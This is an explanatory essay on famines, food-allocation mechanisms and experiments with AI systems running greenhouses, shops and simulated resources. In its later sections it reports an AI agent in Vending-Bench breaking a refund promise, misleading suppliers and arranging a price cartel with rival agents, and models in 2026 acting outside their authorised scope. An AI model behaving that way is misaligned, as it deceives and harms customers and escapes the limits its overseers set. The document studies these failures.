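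After the famine, the state kept much the same system but cut procurement from almost 30% of output at its peak to about 10% by 1965. In the example, a quota of 100 tons instead of 106 would have left region A just enough to eat in the bad year. China had several poor harvests in later decades without another famine, but none was as poor as the 1959 harvest, so the lower quotas may not be the only reason.

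### Ukraine: equal harvests, unequal quotas

About seven million people died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33. Some 40% of the deaths were in Ukraine, where the death rate was several times as high as in Russia. Historians such as Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum think Stalin's government used hunger deliberately against Ukraine, though nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukrainians. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft attribute the high death rate to bad weather in a major grain region and see no special bias against Ukrainians.

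*The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) tests these explanations with records from Soviet archives. It estimates that Ukraine harvested 9.1 million tons of grain in 1932, little more than half of the previous year's crop. The state took 4.2 million tons, which left the rural population about 0.5 kilograms per person per day, when they needed 0.78. If all the grain had stayed in Ukraine, its villages and cities together would have had 0.79 kilograms per person per day. The other republics would have had about 1 kilogram without any Ukrainian grain. The 0.78 kilograms allows for hard physical work and is more than people need to survive, so Ukraine's margin was wider than it looks, although spoilage in storage would have reduced it.

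The weather may not have caused the poor harvest. According to Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine*, Naumenko found in earlier work that weather does not predict the fall in Ukraine's output and that districts with more collective farms had more deaths.

Markevich and colleagues then compared 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Among provinces with the same harvest and urban share, those with more ethnic Ukrainians had more deaths in 1933. An entirely Ukrainian province would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than a province with no Ukrainians, when the normal death rate was about 21 per 1,000. Among provinces with the same share of Ukrainians, harvest size had no clear relation to deaths.

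The pattern is absent from the famine of 1892, under the tsars, which suggests that Ukrainian villages were not simply vulnerable to any food shortage. It also appears among Ukrainians living in Russia and Belarus, but not among other minorities.

To show the size of the effect, Markevich and colleagues recalculated the deaths as if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else. This lowers estimated famine deaths by 92% in Ukraine, from 1.51 million to 0.12 million, and by 77% in the three republics together, from 2.26 million to 0.51 million. The percentages are more useful than the totals, because demographers put Ukraine's famine deaths at 2.6 to 3.9 million, far above the statistical model's prediction.

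The 92% covers every reason Ukrainians died at a higher rate, and grain procurement explains roughly half of it. For a given harvest, the state took a share 18 percentage points higher from an entirely Ukrainian province than from one with no Ukrainians. Moscow also closed Ukraine's borders in January 1933 to stop starving peasants from leaving. Death rates drop sharply on the Russian side of the border, but the drop disappears once Markevich and colleagues account for ethnicity. They take the drop as a sign that the closure caused deaths, but it is better evidence of ethnic bias than of the border's effect.

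No records give famine deaths by ethnicity, so the study infers them from where people died. The victims in mostly Ukrainian areas were probably Ukrainians rather than their non-Ukrainian neighbours, because the Ukrainian share of the rural population there seems to have fallen after the famine and never recovered.

The strongest evidence about motive is in the First Five-Year Plan's targets from 1928, four years before the bad harvest. Officials set production and procurement targets for every province, and where two provinces had the same production target, they planned to take more from the more Ukrainian one. An entirely Ukrainian province would have kept 0.275 kilograms less grain per person per day than one with no Ukrainians, a difference of about a third of a person's needs. The targets show that the planners discriminated before the emergency, but not that they already intended to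 kill, since nobody would have starved at the large harvests they were planning for. Markevich and colleagues leave open when the leadership decided to let Ukrainians die, but hold it responsible regardless.

### What better information would have changed

Better forecasts would have prevented the famine in the Chinese example. The planners expected region A to grow 240 tons, 20% more than the 200 it actually grew. If they had recalculated the quotas from a new estimate just before collection, they could have overestimated both harvests by up to 13% and still left A with the 100 tons it needed. An AI system that reads satellite images might well have a smaller error than that. It would also rely less on reports from local leaders, which would remove much of the reason for a fixed quota.

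The same system would not have saved the Ukrainians. Markevich and colleagues point out that the Soviet government had collected most of the data used in their study, and that its planners had access to it. As Acemoglu warned, better data would only help a planner who wants to punish a region. If he knows that region A has grown exactly 200 tons, he can take 130 and leave 70.

Information and motive are harder to separate in the historical cases than in the example. China's leaders had Peng's warning and chose not to believe it. In Ukraine, distrust may have made the government slow to react, because officials who think peasants are hiding grain will treat a report of crop failure as more resistance. Markevich and colleagues suggest that the Bolsheviks may have been particularly suspicious of Ukrainians. The two famines still differ greatly, because deaths in China followed no strong ethnic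 pattern, and many of the victims lived in the Communist Party's own rural strongholds, including its leaders' home provinces.

Nancy Qian co-wrote both studies, but they differ on the Soviet case. The 2015 paper suggested that inflexible quotas might also help explain the Soviet famine, because productive regions had suffered most there too. The 2024 paper used detailed provincial records and found that ethnicity mattered far more. National totals can therefore make a famine that officials worsened through prejudice look much like one caused by bad forecasts.

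An outsider can tell them apart by comparing places with equal harvests and checking whether the planner took more from some groups than from others. This comparison took about ninety years for the Soviet Union, partly because the government published inflated harvest figures and kept the accurate ones secret. Auditors could make the same comparison for an AI planner within weeks of a harvest if they had its records and an independent measure of the crop. If the government controlled both, the auditors would have the same difficulty that historians of the Soviet Union had.

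In both cases, the people who starved could not leave, keep their own grain or remove the officials, so they had no way to correct a mistaken or malicious quota. A government could put people in the same position whatever software it used. This is more relevant to AI planning than the officials' errors, which are weak evidence of how well an AI would forecast because the officials worked from old paper reports. Economists study these two cases because they were catastrophes, so the cases cannot show how often central planning of food fails.

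### Chile's unfinished experiment

Chile tried to use computers to manage its economy in 1971–73, under the socialist president Salvador Allende. The British management theorist Stafford Beer designed the system, Project Cybersyn, for the country's nationalised industries. Factories sent data such as output, raw materials and worker absences to Santiago by telex, a network for typed messages. A mainframe program compared the new figures with earlier ones and flagged unusual changes. The factory's managers were to have the first chance to fix a problem, and their superiors would hear of it only if they failed. The software provided warnings and forecasts to the people who made the decisions, and was not used to allocate food.

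In October 1972 a strike by lorry owners threatened supplies of food and fuel across Chile. The historian Eden Medina recounts in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) that officials used the telex network to find shortages and available lorries, and to send instructions. This helped the government keep goods moving. But people wrote the messages and decided what to do, so the strike tested fast communication much more than it tested computerised planning.

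Beer's team built a control room, but the system was still a prototype when the military coup of September 1973 ended the project. By then Chile also had high inflation, repeated strikes and bitter political conflict, any of which could have hidden the effect of better factory data. Cybersyn therefore does not show whether a full system would have improved the economy.

### An auction with invented money

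Feeding America, a non-profit organisation, distributes about 300 million pounds (136,000 tonnes) of donated food a year to some 210 regional food banks in the United States. Until 2005 its head office decided what each food bank got. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) describes how a committee of food bank directors, staff and academics, including Prendergast, replaced that system with auctions.

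Under the old system, food banks waited in a queue. Each had a need score, based mainly on the number of poor people in its area, and its place in the queue depended on how much food it had already received relative to that score. When its turn came, head office offered it a truckload, and it had four to six hours to accept. If it refused, the load still counted as food received. Measured by weight, the system was very fair, since a food bank with 1% more need received 1.01% more food.

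Food banks got about three-quarters of their food directly from local donors, and head office knew little about these donations. It offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. "I'm sick of potatoes," its director told Prendergast, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025). Fresh food could also spoil while one food bank after another considered an offer. Hayek's problem of local knowledge arose even in this small, friendly organisation, where nobody was hiding information from a hostile state.

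Since 2005 food banks have bid for truckloads of food with an artificial currency called shares, which they cannot exchange for dollars. Auctions run twice a day on weekdays. Each food bank submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. At midnight Feeding America returns the day's spent shares to all the food banks in proportion to need, so those in the poorest areas do not depend on their ability to raise money. If food banks spent 10,000 shares that day, one with 2% of the total need receives 200.

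Many directors feared that large food banks would outwit small ones, so the committee wrote several rules to prevent this. Secret bids stop a large food bank from paying someone to watch the screen and raise its offer at the last second. Small food banks can borrow shares without interest or bid jointly for a truckload. A food bank can also sell surplus food to the others for shares. Bids can be negative for most goods, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants. John Arnold, a committee member who had told Prendergast that he was a socialist and did not believe in markets, later became one of the system's keenest users.

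### What the prices revealed

Head office had treated a pound of one food as equal to a pound of any other, but the bids showed that food banks valued them very differently. Between 2005 and 2011, one pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Cereal, nappies and pasta were the most expensive categories.

Food banks already had a great deal of produce from local donors, so a little more was worth almost nothing to them. These prices therefore resembled shadow prices, and they do not mean that cereal is 49 times as good for people. They were very useful for deciding which warehouse should receive the next truckload, but a planner who used them to choose a healthy diet would make a serious mistake.

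Prendergast calls food banks that bought more than the average amount of expensive food "food rich" and the others "food poor". By his estimate, a typical food-rich bank gave up over 700,000 pounds of cheap food a year to get about 100,000 more pounds of expensive food. The food poor made the opposite trade. The food rich also left many of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. Compared with the old system, the food poor ended up with 66% more cheap food and 10% more expensive food.

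Food banks no longer received equal pounds of food per client. A quarter received less than half as many pounds as before, and another quarter received about twice as many. These differences would count as a failure under the old objective of equal pounds per client, but they arose because food banks with equal purchasing power relative to need had chosen different things.

A later study, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2022), estimates that the reallocation made the food 21% more valuable, a gain of $115 million a year. Small food banks obtained 72% more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Food banks also chose loads closer to home, which saved another $16 million a year, and donations rose by more than 100 million pounds of food.

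Prendergast helped design the system he was judging, but a separate evaluation by Altmann supports his findings. Altmann used the bids to estimate what each food bank wanted, simulated other ways of sharing out the food, and found that the auctions did much better than the old queue on both welfare and equity. The rise in donations is harder to attribute to the auctions, because Hurricane Katrina struck two months after they began and may have made donors more generous. All these results concern what reached food banks and do not show how many fewer people went hungry. Food banks were still bidding twice a day when Marketplace reported on the system in November 2025.

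### Could a better planner replace the auction?

Prendergast calculates that head office could have designed a somewhat better queue with the information it had, but that it would still have fallen well short of the auctions. An AI planner might have more information. If every food bank had shared its stock records and reported how much refrigerator space it had free, software could probably have avoided sending the potatoes to Idaho.

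However, a well-supplied food bank would then have a reason to understate its stocks, as Chinese villages did, because a full warehouse would mean a smaller delivery. In the auction, it gains nothing by pretending to want more cereal, since it would have to spend shares it could use for something else. An AI planner would need to inspect the warehouses or give people a similar reason to be honest.

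The food banks' directors also evidently preferred to make their own choices. Feeding America offered to have an employee bid on behalf of any food bank that described its needs in general terms. Up to 2011, food banks had accepted only for short periods while their directors were on holiday. A good AI assistant might appeal to them more than a busy employee at head office.

Prendergast thinks the auctions worked partly because of unusual conditions. More than a million pounds of food arrives every day, so a food bank that loses one auction can wait for the next. The food banks also expect to take part for many years, so they have reason to save shares. A village that receives one relief convoy before the rains has neither advantage, and losing one auction could leave it without food for a month.

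Head office also kept a good deal of power, because it calculates need and so determines how many shares each food bank receives. Hostile managers could cut off a food bank's shares as easily as Soviet planners raised a quota. The food bank would then lose about a quarter of its supply but could still collect the rest from local donors, whereas a Ukrainian village in 1933 had no other source of food and no legal way to leave.

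## Experiments in which AI runs a farm, a shop or a shared resource

Human officials set the grain quotas, and human directors bid for the cereal. Since 2018 researchers and companies have let AI systems make comparable decisions on a small scale, such as how to grow vegetables, stock vending machines or share simulated fish. The systems range from specialised control software to general language models such as Claude. People chose the objective beforehand in every case, so the experiments mainly show how well a system pursues an assigned goal and what else it does in the process.

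### Greenhouses run by algorithms

Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands has completed four rounds of its Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge. In each round, five teams of programmers and plant specialists grew the same crop in separate 96-square-metre compartments, with a sixth compartment for comparison. The teams' software read the sensors and set the heating, ventilation, lighting and supply of carbon dioxide, which speeds up growth. The teams mainly aimed for the highest net profit.

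| Round | Crop | Who ran the sixth compartment | Its profit per m² | Best team's profit per m² | Teams that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cucumber | Dutch growers | €21.18 | €24.78 | 1 of 5 |
| 2019–20 | Cherry tomato | Dutch growers | €3.10 | €6.86 | 5 of 5 |
| 2022 | Lettuce | The organisers | €4.64 | €5.93 | 1 of 5 |
| 2024 | Dwarf tomato | The organisers' own algorithm | €0.13 a day | €0.34 a day | 2 of 5 |

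The profits are not comparable between rounds, because the organisers counted different costs each time.

*Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) describes the cucumber trial, which lasted four months. The winning team, Sonoma, used far more artificial light than the growers. It spent €2.08 more per square metre on electricity and earned €5.66 more from its cucumbers. For each kilogram of cucumbers it used 22% less heat and 11% less water than the growers, but 19% more electricity. Its yield of top-grade cucumbers was 6% higher. Much of its software followed a growing policy that people had written, and Hemming and colleagues note that growers could copy the lighting strategy without any AI.

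On average, the five teams earned €16.89, a fifth less than the growers. The lowest-earning team made €7.38. Its software lost its connection, the team gave its plants almost no water for several days, and its harvest never caught up.

Two years later all five teams beat the growers, as Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2020) report in *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*. Three of them did so by less than €0.50 per square metre. The growers harvested about as much as the best teams but spent more to do it. They used 33.0 megajoules of heat per kilogram of tomatoes, compared with the winner's 12.9, and 27.4 litres of water compared with 25.0. Near the end they also doubled the number of stems, which increased the harvest but cost more in labour than it earned. (The published income and cost figures imply higher profits than the published profits, €11.15 for the winner and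 €6.18 for the growers, but the growers come last either way.)

The result is a less clear victory for AI than it looks, because every team still had people involved in its decisions. The trial compared growers with people who had good software, not with software alone.

The organisers made the lettuce round stricter. According to Wageningen University & Research's *Familiar face leads ‘Team Koala’ to win the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*, teams needed permission to change their software after planting, and they paid for each change. The winning team, Koala, used no lamps and very little carbon dioxide, and fitted in slightly more lettuces than the organisers did. The other four teams earned less than the organisers, and one of them lost money. Without the charge of €1 per square metre for each intervention, a second team would have beaten the organisers, according to the figures in *Lettuce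 Production in Intelligent Greenhouses*.

In the 2024 Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, the teams lost access to their software after the first two weeks, and it ran for about two months without crashing. Maree, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* that the winner, IDEAS, produced the equivalent of 45 kilograms per square metre a year, compared with 35 for the organisers' algorithm. Commercial growers of tall cherry tomatoes typically get 30. Most of the gain came from fitting many small plants into the space, which HortiDaily's *WUR announces winners of Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* calls an "all-or-nothing strategy". Each team grew only one crop in one compartment, so the results can't show how often the strategy would succeed.

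The software became more independent over the four rounds, but the comparison became less demanding. Commercial growers took part only in the rounds when teams could still step in, so no round has yet tested locked software against them. In the rounds with restricted access, the organisers ran the sixth compartment themselves, by hand in 2022 and with an algorithm in 2024. A fifth round is due in 2026, but Wageningen University & Research's *Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* page gives neither a crop nor a date.

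*iGrow* (2021) reports that its own system achieved a 10% higher yield and a 93% higher net profit than planting experts in a Chinese tomato pilot. The system repeatedly updated its plan with new data from the greenhouse. Thin margins can produce such a large increase in profit. For example, a grower with an income of 100 and costs of 89 makes a profit of 11. If income rises by 10% and costs stay the same, profit rises to 21, an increase of 91%.

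### The harvest date

In the last two rounds, every team's software harvested too late. Harvesting the dwarf tomatoes 5 to 11 days earlier would have raised the winner's profit by 17% and the runner-up's by 50%. The organisers paid for at most 150 grams of ripe fruit per pot, but the plants carried between 219 and 283 grams.

Maree and colleagues suggest that some teams may have waited deliberately, because a plant picked too early was worth nothing, while one picked late only cost a little more to keep. They also think timing the harvest is hard because a camera above the plants can't see the lower fruit. The lettuce round provides another clue, because the programs that grew a full-sized crop in late winter timed that trial harvest quite accurately, but all of them harvested late three months later, when the days were longer and warmer.

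The climate computer could apply new settings every five minutes, and the software could measure their effect on temperature almost at once. The software chose a harvest date only once per crop. The systems performed best on decisions they could correct quickly. A planting plan or a decision to open a grain reserve is much more like choosing a harvest date, because it is harder to correct quickly.

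People also did much of the work in these "autonomous" greenhouses. In the early rounds, staff pruned the plants, picked the crop, and counted and weighed the fruit for the software. In 2022 they chose the irrigation and nutrients, and in 2024 they moved the pots apart and checked the leaves for pests. One team's 2024 software measured water needs by weighing some of the pots. A change in the number of pots on the scale caused it to stop watering altogether until the team got permission to intervene.

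The objective also left out the plants' appearance. Customers buy these dwarf tomatoes partly as ornamental plants, but the organisers had no reliable way to score appearance, so they used the weight of ripe fruit as a proxy. Teams lost no profit when crowded plants grew thin stems and became tangled, or when some had yellow leaves.

### A shop that customers could talk round

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, they told it to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, suppliers and prices and answered customers by message, while Andon Labs staff handled the goods, as The Decoder reports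 in *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*.

Claudius was good at finding unusual products, such as Dutch specialities, but it struggled to refuse requests. Employees talked it into selling cubes of tungsten, an expensive metal, for a tiny fraction of their cost. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. The shop lost money, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* concluded that the company would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

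For the second phase, Anthropic used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, added better tools such as a customer database, and opened machines in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic changed the models, tools and working procedures during the same period, so the results don't show how much each contributed. One useful change was a simple requirement that Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

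Customers could still manipulate the AI, according to The Decoder, and it still made legal errors. It was once ready to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Anthropic describes the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" as wide.

An agent that gives way to whoever is asking would be a greater risk for a food agency. Each exception it granted to a persuasive village leader would reduce the rations of people who had no chance to speak to it. A fixed rule would prevent this, but the agency would lose some of the flexibility that made a conversational agent attractive.

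### Vending machines with rivals

Andon Labs also tests models in a simulated business, where it can repeat the same task many times. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original version, in which the agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2 for its location, orders stock by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But its results varied widely, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. One agent tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime, and others forgot orders or assumed that deliveries had arrived before they had, then failed to recover.

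Later models kept going for a whole simulated year. Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (February 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, compared with the previous record of about $5,500. It achieved some of this dishonestly, by promising a customer a refund and then deciding not to pay, and by misleading suppliers to get lower prices.

In a version with several competing machines, the same model persuaded its three rivals to charge the same prices, including $3 for a bottle of water. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, but they did not tell it to form a cartel. Andon Labs saw signs that the model had identified the setting as a simulation, so it might behave differently with real customers. Still, if a government licensed four grain-trading agents to spread power, the agents could agree on a single price that every household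 would have to pay. This could happen even if the agents had different owners and developers, as long as they could write to one another.

It would probably be better to let the agents communicate and keep a record that a competition authority can read. If regulators banned such messages, the agents could not arrange useful things either, such as sharing a lorry. An authority that reads the messages would catch a cartel like this one, because the agents agreed on their prices in plain English. It might miss agents that learned to match each other's prices without communicating.

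### Five fishers and one lake

A price cartel harms buyers, but some failures of cooperation harm everybody involved. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) present in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tests whether language models can share a resource that replenishes itself. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining fish double in number before the next month, up to the limit of 100:

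next month's stock = the smaller of 100 and 2 × (stock − total catch).

If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, the lake is finished. The agents succeed if it lasts 12 months.

The agents can safely take 50 tonnes a month from a full lake, or 10 each. If they take 12 each, a fifth too much, the stock falls from 100 tonnes to 40 and recovers only to 80. Taking another 60 tonnes leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents catch everything that is left. Each has then caught 32 tonnes, nearly three-quarters less than the 120 they would each have caught over the year at 10 tonnes a month.

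Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in this lake and in two similar settings, a shared pasture and a polluted river. Most of the models nearly always destroyed the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. The main difficulty was that many agents did not work out how their catch would affect the group's future. They did much better when the prompt told them what would happen if everyone took as much as they did. The monthly discussions also helped, because agents used them to negotiate limits.

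A replication by Curvo and colleagues (2025) confirmed that large models could cooperate with or without this prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. It also tested newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and found that when strong and weak models shared a lake, the strong ones could lead the weak ones to fish more carefully. But better reasoning doesn't always produce better cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) used a different game, in which players may pay into a common pot that grows and is then shared equally. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, cooperated less than some ordinary models. Each player in that game earns more by keeping their own money, so an agent that reasons well about its own interest may be a worse partner.

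Household AI agents sharing an aquifer would face much the same problem as the fishers, but with less information. Agents in GovSim know the exact stock and regrowth rule, whereas nobody knows precisely how much water an aquifer holds or how quickly rain refills it, so the safe limit is open to dispute. A public limit on pumping, checked with meters, would protect the water without relying on the agents to limit their own use.

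### A planner that practised on simulated workers

An earlier experiment had an AI act as the authority that sets the rules. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built a small simulated economy whose workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. The workers differed in skill and learned by trial and error how to earn more for their effort. At the same time, a separate AI planner learned how to tax them. It set a rate for each income band and shared the revenue equally among the workers.

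The researchers chose productivity multiplied by equality as the planner's objective. A 10% fall in output combined with a 12% rise in equality would therefore count as a slight improvement, since 0.9 × 1.12 is just over 1. By this measure, the planner's taxes did 16% better than those from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one period and little in the next. The planner could respond because it had millions of simulated steps to practise in, and no real family went without food while it tried a bad tax. A finance ministry can perhaps try a tax only one year at a time. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it still demonstrates well that people change their behaviour in response to a planner's rules, so a planner that treats their past behaviour as fixed will be wrong.

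### Agents in late 2026

Many of these results come from models that developers have long since replaced. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model fails half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The newest agents can therefore do long tasks well, but nobody has a dependable estimate of how long those tasks can be. METR's tasks are mostly in software, where a program either works or doesn't, so even a better estimate would be weak evidence of skill in managing a harvest.

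During 2026, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic reported that agents had acted outside their authorised scope. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped a planned release, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

An agent told to secure a ministry's maize supply might do something similar by signing contracts that nobody had approved. In 2024 the greenhouse organisers guarded against such actions by blocking all network traffic to and from the teams' software except sensor data, camera images and a fixed list of settings. The software could still overheat the tomatoes, but it couldn't order equipment such as a new boiler. A ministry could restrict a grain-reserve system just as narrowly, but this becomes harder the more it wants the system to negotiate with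 traders and hauliers.

### From a greenhouse to a national harvest

A greenhouse keeps out most of what makes farming unpredictable. Its managers can buy light and heat, and they find out within minutes whether the air is too dry. A ministry planning maize for a whole country cannot control rainfall, and it has to wait for the harvest to see how well its plan worked. Better sensors would reveal some mistakes earlier in the season, but usually too late to plant something else.

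The evidence covers hardly any rare shocks. The Greenhouse Challenge has had five crop cycles, counting both lettuce crops. If a serious pest struck one cycle in twenty, there would be a 77% chance (0.95 to the power of 5) that none of the five included it. Teams could practise in simulators, and *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control* (2025) describes how the runner-up among 46 groups used four simulators to tune its lettuce-growing software. But the cucumber and cherry tomato models that Wageningen supplied in the early rounds did not simulate water shortages, pests or diseases.

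A price change can also erase a good strategy's advantage. Sonoma's strategy of using bright lamps earned more than the growers' strategy at the 2018 electricity price, but the two would have earned equal profits if electricity had cost 2.7 times as much. A rise of that size is plausible, since the organisers charged teams €0.08 per kilowatt-hour in the daytime in the 2020 round and €0.30 in 2024. A system that knew the new price could dim its lamps within minutes, but a country that had planted the wrong crop would have to wait for the next season.

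Districts might exaggerate their needs to get more fertiliser, a problem that doesn't arise when an AI waters cucumbers. In small tests with little at stake, people and AI agents also got round systems by persuasion, as in Project Vend, by avoidance, as the simulated taxpayers did, and by fixing prices. If an AI were sharing out a country's fertiliser budget, people would have much stronger reasons to look for weaknesses, and some would have AI systems to help them.

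Failure in these experiments does far less harm than it would in a national food system. The team that nearly stopped watering in 2018 finished about €1,300 behind the growers over its whole compartment, and no one went hungry. In a country that harvests two million tonnes of maize, a plan that reduced the crop by 10% would lose four million 50-kilogram sacks, enough energy to feed more than 900,000 adults for a year. Imports and reserves might cover the loss if the country could pay for the imports and the AI system had not also been managing the reserves.

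The greenhouse results are good enough to justify letting software control irrigation or the air in a grain store, where sensors reveal a fault quickly and a worker can take over, but not letting it set a national planting plan. A ministry could start to test software for that larger job by having it make recommendations for some districts while officials decide as usual in others. The ministry would need to compare harvests over several years, but ten districts that share one drought would still provide only one test of how the system copes with drought.

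## What people choose when they are asked

Researchers set the objective in the greenhouse, shop and fishing experiments. Other researchers have asked the people affected to set it, or to vote on a rule that a computer proposed. The most detailed of these studies concerns surplus food in Pittsburgh.

### Twenty-three people and their stand-ins

412 Food Rescue is a charity that collects food shops and canteens would otherwise throw away. A donor calls, a dispatcher chooses a recipient such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations. They often chose whichever organisation was convenient or came to mind, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation shortens volunteers' drives but favours wealthier areas, where many donors are.

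In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping the people involved settle this trade-off. They recruited three employees of the charity, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. In 40 to 50 questions, each participant chose which of two imaginary recipients should get the donation. The questions covered eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the neighbourhood and the number of weeks since the last donation.

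Software then estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor. A recipient's score is the weighted sum of its factors, and the method assumes that people judge scores with some random error. If each judgement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that someone prefers X to Y is

Φ((score of X − score of Y) / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 1 point gives a 76% chance and a lead of 3 points gives 98%. The software adjusts the weights until these chances fit the person's answers as well as possible.

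Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand and compared it with the learned model, and ten chose the learned model. Fourteen of the fifteen tested both versions on 50 new questions. On average, the learned models matched 83% of people's choices and the handwritten rules matched 78%. One man from a food pantry kept his own rule, although it matched 76% of his choices and the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should follow principles rather than a series of reactions to cases.

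How people were asked also changed some answers. One employee favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote her rule, but when she compared pairs, she thought about the day's work and gave more weight to travel time. She eventually chose the second version, but it isn't obvious which was her real preference. A ministry could get a different objective by asking farmers about principles than by asking the same farmers about cases.

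### How much each vote counted

For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all eligible organisations. The Borda rule, a points system like the one in the earlier five-voter example, then combines the rankings. In each ranking of m organisations, the one in k-th place receives m − k points.

All but one of the participants thought that votes should be weighted by a person's role rather than counted equally, and Lee and colleagues used the average of the weights the participants proposed.

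| Group | People | Share of the vote | Votes per person, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity employees | 3 | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 |

One employee therefore counted for about as much as five people from recipient organisations. Thirteen of the fifteen participants who answered this question gave the employees the most weight because they knew the whole operation. But the employees' models put much more weight on travel time and the date of the last donation than other people's models did, so deferring to their experience also moved the objective towards their priorities. One volunteer noticed that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it, but she trusted the charity less.

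Lee and colleagues think participants could hardly have gained from giving false answers, because the same model is used in many unpredictable decisions. This is convincing for travel time, which changes with every donor, but less so for poverty, because the manager of a pantry in a very poor area can expect a heavier weight on poverty to help the pantry every time. One pantry's manager, with three votes in a hundred, could not have achieved much by answering falsely, but a well-organised group of districts in a national programme might sway the results.

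### What changed in the distribution of food

*WeBuildAI* (2019) tested the result on the charity's records from March to August 2018, which covered 1,760 donations and 380 eligible organisations.

| | Human dispatchers | Algorithm built from the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Most donations to a single organisation | 59 | 20 |
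| Gini index (0 if all receive the same, 100 if one receives everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread food more widely, sent more of it to poor areas and still shortened the typical journey. It could do all three because the dispatchers, who were busy and worked largely from memory, had not been balancing these goals as well as possible.

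The study is weaker evidence for the value of voting. A program that picked recipients at random achieved a Gini index of 32, so replacing the dispatchers' habits with almost any systematic method would have made the distribution more even. The votes may explain why the algorithm also favoured poorer areas, but the study did not compare it with a simple formula written by a competent outsider. The study was also a simulation, which accounted for opening hours and types of food but not for problems such as a full refrigerator or an unanswered phone.

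### What became of the vote

The researchers had long intended the method for real use. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) described the Pittsburgh project, with a few dozen voters and hundreds of possible recipients. By 2019 the team had built a screen for the charity's existing software that showed the top twelve organisations and how each group had ranked them, and planned field deployment as the next step.

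The charity later got a ranking tool, though apparently a different one. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes Suggested Nonprofits, a feature of the dispatch platform that 412 Food Rescue and its partners use, and traces it to research with Lee. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, and ranks the others higher if they are close to the donor or have not received anything for a while. A dispatcher then decides which organisation gets the food. The account mentions no personal models or vote. It says the tool does not yet use data on food insecurity because the figures have gaps in some of the areas where partners work. A dispatch coordinator at 412 Food Rescue praises the tool for helping staff reach newer and underserved organisations, but the account includes no before-and-after figures.

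Some of the factors that participants named went into daily use, but nothing in these accounts shows that the vote ever ranked a live donation. The reasons may be practical, since a platform that moved 43.5 million pounds of food for many charities in 2023 would need a panel in each city and someone to keep every panel up to date.

Volunteers at 412 Food Rescue now influence its work in a more ordinary way, through their comments. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to sort these comments into seven categories. Each month, the tool also sends the staff a ranking of donors and recipients based on past comments. This helps the staff notice complaints, but they decide what to do about them.

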